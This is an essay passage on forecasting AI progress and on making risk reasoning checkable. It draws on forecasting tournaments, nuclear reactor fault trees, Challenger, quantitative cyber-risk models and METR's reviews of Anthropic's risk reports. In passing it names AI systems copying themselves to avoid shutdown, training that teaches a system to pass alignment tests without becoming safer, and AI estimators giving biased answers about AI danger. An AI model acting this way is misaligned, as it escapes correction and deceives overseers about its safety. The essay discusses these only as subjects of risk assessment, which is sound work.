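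Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too high. In a public survey that opened in late 2024, forecasters predicted AI test scores for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median for FrontierMath was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. They were also close on several other tests, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. In an earlier tournament with cash prizes, according to an Open Philanthropy analysis, forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and economic indicators. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

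### What the insiders may have had

Todd's ranking compares groups defined by who their members are, and nobody recorded which members had built a model, so it can't be used to compare tacit judgment with explicit models. If company leaders did forecast better, skill is only one of at least three possible reasons.

Insiders at AI companies may have forecast progress well because they have tacit knowledge. People who train AI systems every week get the quick feedback that intuition needs, at least about which methods work. Insiders may instead have private information. A chief executive who has seen an unreleased model's test results can predict the next six months without unusual insight. Or insiders may simply be optimists, since their companies need investors. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look like a good forecaster whenever progress is rapid.

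LEAP offers weak evidence that working close to AI does not give people better knowledge, since its industry panellists made similar forecasts to its economists and policy researchers. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. But only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the group average could easily hide an advantage among those 20.

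A better test would use forecasts over several time horizons. Private information should help most over a few months and hardly at all over five years, while tacit knowledge of which methods work might last longer. To distinguish either from optimism, researchers need questions on which a well-informed person would expect less than the crowd does. The 2025 survey included one such question, on how much the public would come to care about AI. Staff of the AI Futures Project did especially well on it because they expected slower growth than other forecasters. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of them, who came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. That fits the selection claim, since the group is known for building models, and optimism alone doesn't explain it. But three people from one organisation are a small sample, and their worst results came on tests where they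 had predicted too much progress.

### Reading the curve

Todd's account of his own errors is more informative about method than his ranking. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. He had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12.

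A short calculation guards against the second mistake. Test scores can't double for ever, so it is better to extrapolate the odds, which are the score divided by the remaining share:

odds = p / (1 − p)

In late 2024, the best FrontierMath score was 2 percent, or odds of 0.020. At the end of 2025 it was 40.7 percent, or odds of 0.686, about 34 times as high. Another year of growth at that rate would give odds of about 23, or a score of 96 percent. The best score had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

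The calculation looks less impressive with a different starting point. OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, raised the best score to 24 percent. Starting from there, the odds only slightly more than doubled during 2025, and the same method gives 60 percent for the end of 2026. Both answers are much closer to the truth than Todd's forecast of 32 percent, but he made it in August 2025 and could not have used the year-end score. The formula prevents a misreading of the curve, but forecasters still have to judge which data points to include.

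The same is true of Todd's halfway forecasts. Suppose the old trend implies a score of 20 percent and the new one 90. A forecaster who can't choose between them might say 55, which neither trend predicts. Writing both trends down would at least have shown that the forecast should have had two peaks, near 20 and 90. A rule of always continuing the latest trend would have been right here, but it would have been wrong if progress had slowed again. The case for such a rule is its record over many questions, including those in the Persuasion Tournament.

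The mathematics problem had no trend to extrapolate. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd thought there might be a larger gap between solving those and having a new idea. Extrapolating test scores doesn't estimate that gap, so he had to judge it, as did the researchers who forecast 2054.

### Progress is not harm

Someone who forecasts AI progress well may still forecast its effects on people poorly. In the Persuasion Tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

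People who expect slower AI progress don't always expect less harm. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel usually predict a little less progress than experts, but in mid-2026 they gave a higher probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median expert 62 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. This is compatible with the tiny probabilities superforecasters have given for extinction, because an event of that size is far less severe.

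The clearest evidence comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study of people who disagreed about AI catastrophe. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

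Both groups expected AI to outperform people across more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 percent chance and the concerned group 88. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing gives a rough figure for the risk once it exists:

sceptics: 0.0012 / 0.90 ≈ 0.0013

concerned: 0.20 / 0.88 ≈ 0.23

The figures are 0.13 percent and 23 percent, so nearly all of the disagreement remains. It is about what happens after powerful AI arrives, including how often AI systems develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society responds.

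The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes, so a good record of forecasting test scores will settle little of the dispute. The two sides may still have disagreed about the next few years, because a crux can be weak either when both sides expect the same answer or when neither would change its mind much.

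The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances, 30 and 40 percent respectively, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the sceptics' confidence about this century therefore depended on slow change. A sceptic who has since underestimated AI several times has a reason to expect some of that later risk sooner. How much is a matter of judgment, because solving mathematical problems early doesn't show that AI systems will also take control early.

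The groups also disagreed about method. The concerned participants put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted could predict much. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group began the summary of their own position with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. One reader noticed that the sceptics left this claim out when they summarised the concerned side. The same idea is behind the survival tree that Soares proposed to Carlsmith.

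## Legibility: what is gained when others can check the reasoning

Legibility is the degree to which outsiders can follow and check reasoning. Hinton's 20 percent estimate has little legibility, a written argument has more, and a spreadsheet with a source for every input has more still. After arguing for eight weeks, the sceptics and concerned participants still disagreed almost as much as when they began, but each side could by then describe the other's reasoning.

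### Legible errors and illegible successes

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank by 0.1 percent a year on average when public debt was above 90 percent of national output. Politicians cited the result in favour of spending cuts. In 2013, a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, obtained their spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. He and two colleagues recalculated the average as growth of 2.2 percent. The formula error explained only a small part of the difference, most of which came from missing years of data and a weighting rule that gave one bad year in New Zealand as much influence as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but defended the weighting. Because others could read the spreadsheet, they could separate the mistake from a choice that economists can reasonably dispute.

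In 1913, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, then a clerk in Madras, sent G. H. Hardy at Cambridge pages of formulas with almost no proofs. Other Cambridge mathematicians had already turned him away. Hardy couldn't derive some of the formulas, but he decided that nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. Mathematicians later proved most of them. A few, including one about prime numbers, were wrong, and readers couldn't tell which from the letter because it included so few proofs.

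Legibility is separate from accuracy, and it matters most when nobody can measure accuracy directly. Mathematicians could eventually prove or refute Ramanujan's formulas, but outsiders can check only the reasoning behind an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe.

### Why institutions turn to numbers

The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that institutions adopt strict quantitative rules mainly when outsiders distrust their judgment. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs, but the Corps at first had a lot of freedom in how it counted them. It adopted increasingly detailed rules after railways, electricity companies and rival federal agencies began to attack its projects. French state engineers, whose position was more secure,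 also calculated costs and benefits but kept more discretion. British actuaries, who also had high standing, told a parliamentary committee in the 1850s that no fixed formula could replace their judgment.

If Porter is right, a published model may be better evidence of the pressure on an institution than of how well its staff reason. AI companies now face such pressure. Jackson and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to carry out "systemic risk modeling" with state-of-the-art methods, but doesn't define those methods. Once rules require every developer to produce a model, having one will no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

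Numbers can still be useful if Porter's thesis is right, because distrust can be justified and people who distrust an institution can use its numbers against it. In 1979, a US federal committee had to decide whether to let the Tennessee Valley Authority finish the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish. The dam was nearly complete, but the committee's economists found that the remaining costs alone exceeded the benefits, and the committee refused permission. Without a calculation, opponents could only have offered their opinion of the dam's value against the builder's. Congress later overrode the committee by exempting the dam from the law.

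Others can also easily replace an explicit model's inputs. Forecasters could rerun Cotra's Bio Anchors model with new growth rates, and critics of Carlsmith's tree could show which premise they disputed. Even a rough number makes an error easier to notice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly records show no rise, the modellers know they have to explain the discrepancy, whereas someone who predicted a "significant" rise could keep defending the forecast for years.

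### What legibility costs

People whose reasoning will be checked tend to choose work that is easy to present. Jackson and colleagues warn that modellers often quantify the factors they have data on instead of the causal factors that matter most. For example, a company can easily report an AI system's score on an alignment test. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training made a system safer or just taught it to do well on such tests.

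People can also put effort into making their reasoning look rigorous. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that more detailed models were worth building with the available data, because the detail could give a false sense of accuracy. Length has a similar effect. Anthropic's second general risk report is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Few outsiders have time to check an argument that long, even if it states every step.

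The most serious drawback may be that decision-makers ignore people who are right but can't put their reasons into the required form. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he was asked to quantify his concerns and couldn't. He could only say that the cold was taking them "away from goodness". Managers overruled the engineers, and the seals the engineers were worried about failed and destroyed the shuttle.

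But the data for a model existed. In 1989, the statistician Siddhartha Dalal and two colleagues fitted a formula to the records of earlier flights. They estimated that a launch at that day's temperature had at least a 13 percent chance of a catastrophic seal failure, compared with about 2 percent at 60 degrees Fahrenheit. The managers were wrong to treat the lack of a number as a reason to launch. Boisjoly's judgment was sound, and a statistician could probably have turned it into a model that others could check within a few days.

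### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power offers a longer record of what happens when an institution models a catastrophe. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Jackson and colleagues, who take it as an inspiration for AI risk models, describe it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

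A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, studied two plants, one of each main American reactor type. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the human errors and failures of pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that route leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 years. The team added up the routes and put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

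The hardest part was estimating how often several parts would fail together. Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each fails one time in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. If one cause always disables both, they fail together one time in 1,000. When the team didn't know where between these limits the answer lay, it sometimes took their geometric mean:

√(10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵

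That is about one in 30,000, but no fact about pumps supports it. The true figure could be 30 times higher or lower.

The study's summary drew heavy criticism for comparing the danger from 100 nuclear plants with the danger from meteorites. The commission then appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group thought the method was sound and a real advance. It couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but was confident that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It blamed thin data, poor treatment of joint failures and human behaviour, and questionable statistics, including the rule for the two pumps. It also found that readers struggled to trace a calculation through the study from start to finish, which shows that an explicit model can still be very hard for anyone but its builders to check.

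In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. But one of the study's findings didn't depend on that figure. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a reactor's largest pipes, while the study estimated that small breaks were about ten times as frequent, and that small leaks, routine disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the total risk. The Lewis group complained that the commission's priorities didn't reflect this.

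Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped as it would through a small break. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified the kind of accident to worry about, though they hadn't predicted this particular one because the reactor came from a different manufacturer than the ones they had studied.

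Its overall figure did less well. American commercial reactors had by then operated for a combined 400 years or so. The chance of a meltdown in that time was 2 percent at the study's estimated rate of one in 20,000 per year, and 18 percent at a rate of one in 2,000. The accident was nine times as likely at the higher rate, which is some evidence that the study's estimate was too low, though a single partial meltdown can't establish the correct rate.

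AI risk models may show the same pattern. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested that two models could disagree widely about the expected damage and still agree on which precaution would help most. However, Rasmussen's team knew what a reactor's parts were and had records of how often many of them failed. Jackson and colleagues stress that this kind of analysis assumes people can identify in advance how a system might fail, which is much harder for AI. A ranking of AI risks could therefore leave out the most important one.

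### How the newer AI risk models work

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, have adapted these techniques to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out their procedure, which they have tested mostly on cyberattacks.

There are far too many possible attacks to model each one, so the modelers classify them by attacker, target and method, then pick combinations as scenarios to represent the rest. Each scenario becomes a calculation with four kinds of parameter: how many groups attempt such an attack, how often each one tries, how likely each stage is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.

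The modellers first estimate these for attackers who use little or no AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups each make 20 attempts a year. An attack has three stages, with success probabilities of 50, 40 and 25 percent, so 5 percent of attempts succeed. At $2 million per success, the expected damage is

10 × 20 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year

Next they choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on Cybench, the test of hacking skill. The score is an input and doesn't measure risk by itself. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* finds that much current practice misses this distinction. Experts then estimate how each parameter would change if attackers had a system with a given score. They use the IDEA protocol, in which they research the question and answer privately, discuss their reasons, and answer privately again before someone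 combines the results. The private rounds are meant to keep a confident speaker from swaying the others.

Suppose the experts conclude that AI would raise the number of groups to 12, the attempts per group to 30, and the success probabilities of the three stages to 60, 50 and 30 percent. Now 9 percent of attempts succeed, and the expected damage is

12 × 30 × 0.09 × $2 million = $64.8 million a year

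No single change exceeds 50%, but together they more than triple the damage. The breakdown shows that more groups multiply the damage by 1.2, more attempts by 1.5, and better success rates together by 1.8. If a company prevented only the improvement in success rates, the total would fall to $36 million.

In the real procedure, each estimate is a range, and the modellers combine the ranges by simulation. The result is a statement such as "there is a 10 percent chance that yearly damage exceeds $200 million", which a regulator can compare with a limit set in advance. US aviation rules set such a limit, requiring failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers can't test that directly, so they have to rely partly on analysis.

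### Too few experts and no outcomes to check against

The procedure depends on the few experts who understand both AI and the area of risk. Workshop participants discussed two possible substitutes, superforecasters and AI systems. Superforecasters do as well as specialists on some questions, but nobody knows whether they can judge how far a particular AI skill would help with one technical step of an attack. AI systems can play the part of experts at much lower cost, and their estimates sometimes correlate closely with human ones. But estimates that correlate closely with human ones could still be consistently too high or too low, and groups of human experts also disagree with each other. Asking AI systems how dangerous AI systems are is also circular, and a system capable enough to recognise the purpose of the question might give biased answers.

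The other main problem is validation. Since no AI catastrophe has happened, modellers can at best check parts of a model. For example, they could run a trial in which novices try one stage of a hacking task with or without an AI system, then compare the measured difference with the experts' estimate. A good match would support one parameter but leave the rest of the chain untested. Past incidents are of limited help because sources often disagree about how much damage an attack did and rarely record whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will also get harder to find out what attackers could have done without it.

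A model that includes only some of the possible scenarios, as Carlsmith's tree does, gives a lower bound on the total risk. That may be enough to compare precautions, but a regulator who wants assurance that the risk is below a limit needs an upper bound.

Modellers can reduce some of these problems by keeping a list of every assumption, the evidence for it and how confident they are in it. When a much more capable AI system comes out, they can see which entries to revise. Participants thought events like this should prompt an update, since a yearly schedule could leave a model out of date for months.

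### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Companies' own risk assessments show what outside checking can add. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight numbered claims in the argument, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

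That second claim rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the way the company trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. Anthropic's conclusion is "unlikely" from the first and last lines and "somewhat unlikely" from the middle two. Their combined strength depends on whether they are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at even odds, and that each line alone would lower the probability to 20 percent if "unlikely" and 35 percent if "somewhat unlikely". If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 2 percent. If they all reflect the same underlying evidence, it stays near 20 percent. Because the argument is laid out this way, a reviewer can ask which case is closer to the truth.

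Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

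When two assessments agree that the risk is low but for different reasons, the difference matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because training has given the models good aims, it might stay low as they improve, but if it is low because they can't yet do enough damage, it could rise with the next model. Someone who compared only the two verdicts would miss the difference.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May on another part of Anthropic's previous report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The argument relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests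 of the model, persuaded it instead. METR could find the miscounted answer because Anthropic had shared material beyond the published report. If Anthropic had stated only that the risk was very low, the statement would have been just as correct, but reviewers could not have found the flaws in the reasoning behind it.

These reviews also show how much legibility can depend on access. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it didn't remove anything. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more private information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR published its main conclusions and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The reasoning was fairly legible to METR but much less so to everyone else, who had to trust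 METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can check their work. If an evaluator announces only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether its investigation was careful or lenient. The workshop's participants wanted some limits on publication, because a detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker. They favoured publishing a model's general findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies.

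### When to demand a model that adds no accuracy

A decision-maker can have good reason to require a model even if building it doesn't improve the first estimate. Suppose 20 percent of experts' assessments contain an error serious enough to lead to the wrong decision. Reviewers who see only a final number catch one such error in ten, and reviewers who see a model catch half. Suppose also that writing models distracts the experts, so that 25 percent of their assessments now contain a serious error. The share of errors that get through is

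without a model: 0.20 × 0.9 = 18 percent

with a model: 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent

The decision-maker does better with the model, although the experts do worse. But if nobody competent examines the models and only one error in ten is still caught, errors get through in 22.5 percent of cases. A government that requires risk models without paying for people to check them could end up worse off than if it had asked only for a number.

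The case for an explicit model is strongest when the person making the estimate has an interest in the answer and no record of accurate forecasts on similar questions. Both are true of an AI company that assesses its own product for catastrophic risk. A model also helps people bound by a decision they had no say in, because it gives them specific reasoning to contest. It helps those who must revisit the decision as AI improves, because they can see which assumptions it relied on. The case is weak for an experienced nurse who thinks a baby is getting an infection, because she has had years of feedback and the baby may not be able to wait for a written argument.

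The requirement should also fall mainly on whoever wants to go ahead. At the *Challenger* meeting, the people who wanted to delay had to prove that the launch was unsafe, and they lost because they couldn't quantify the risk. A regulator could instead require a company to supply a model before it releases a powerful AI system, while letting its engineers object in plain words. An objection that nobody can yet quantify would then be a reason to investigate further before the release.
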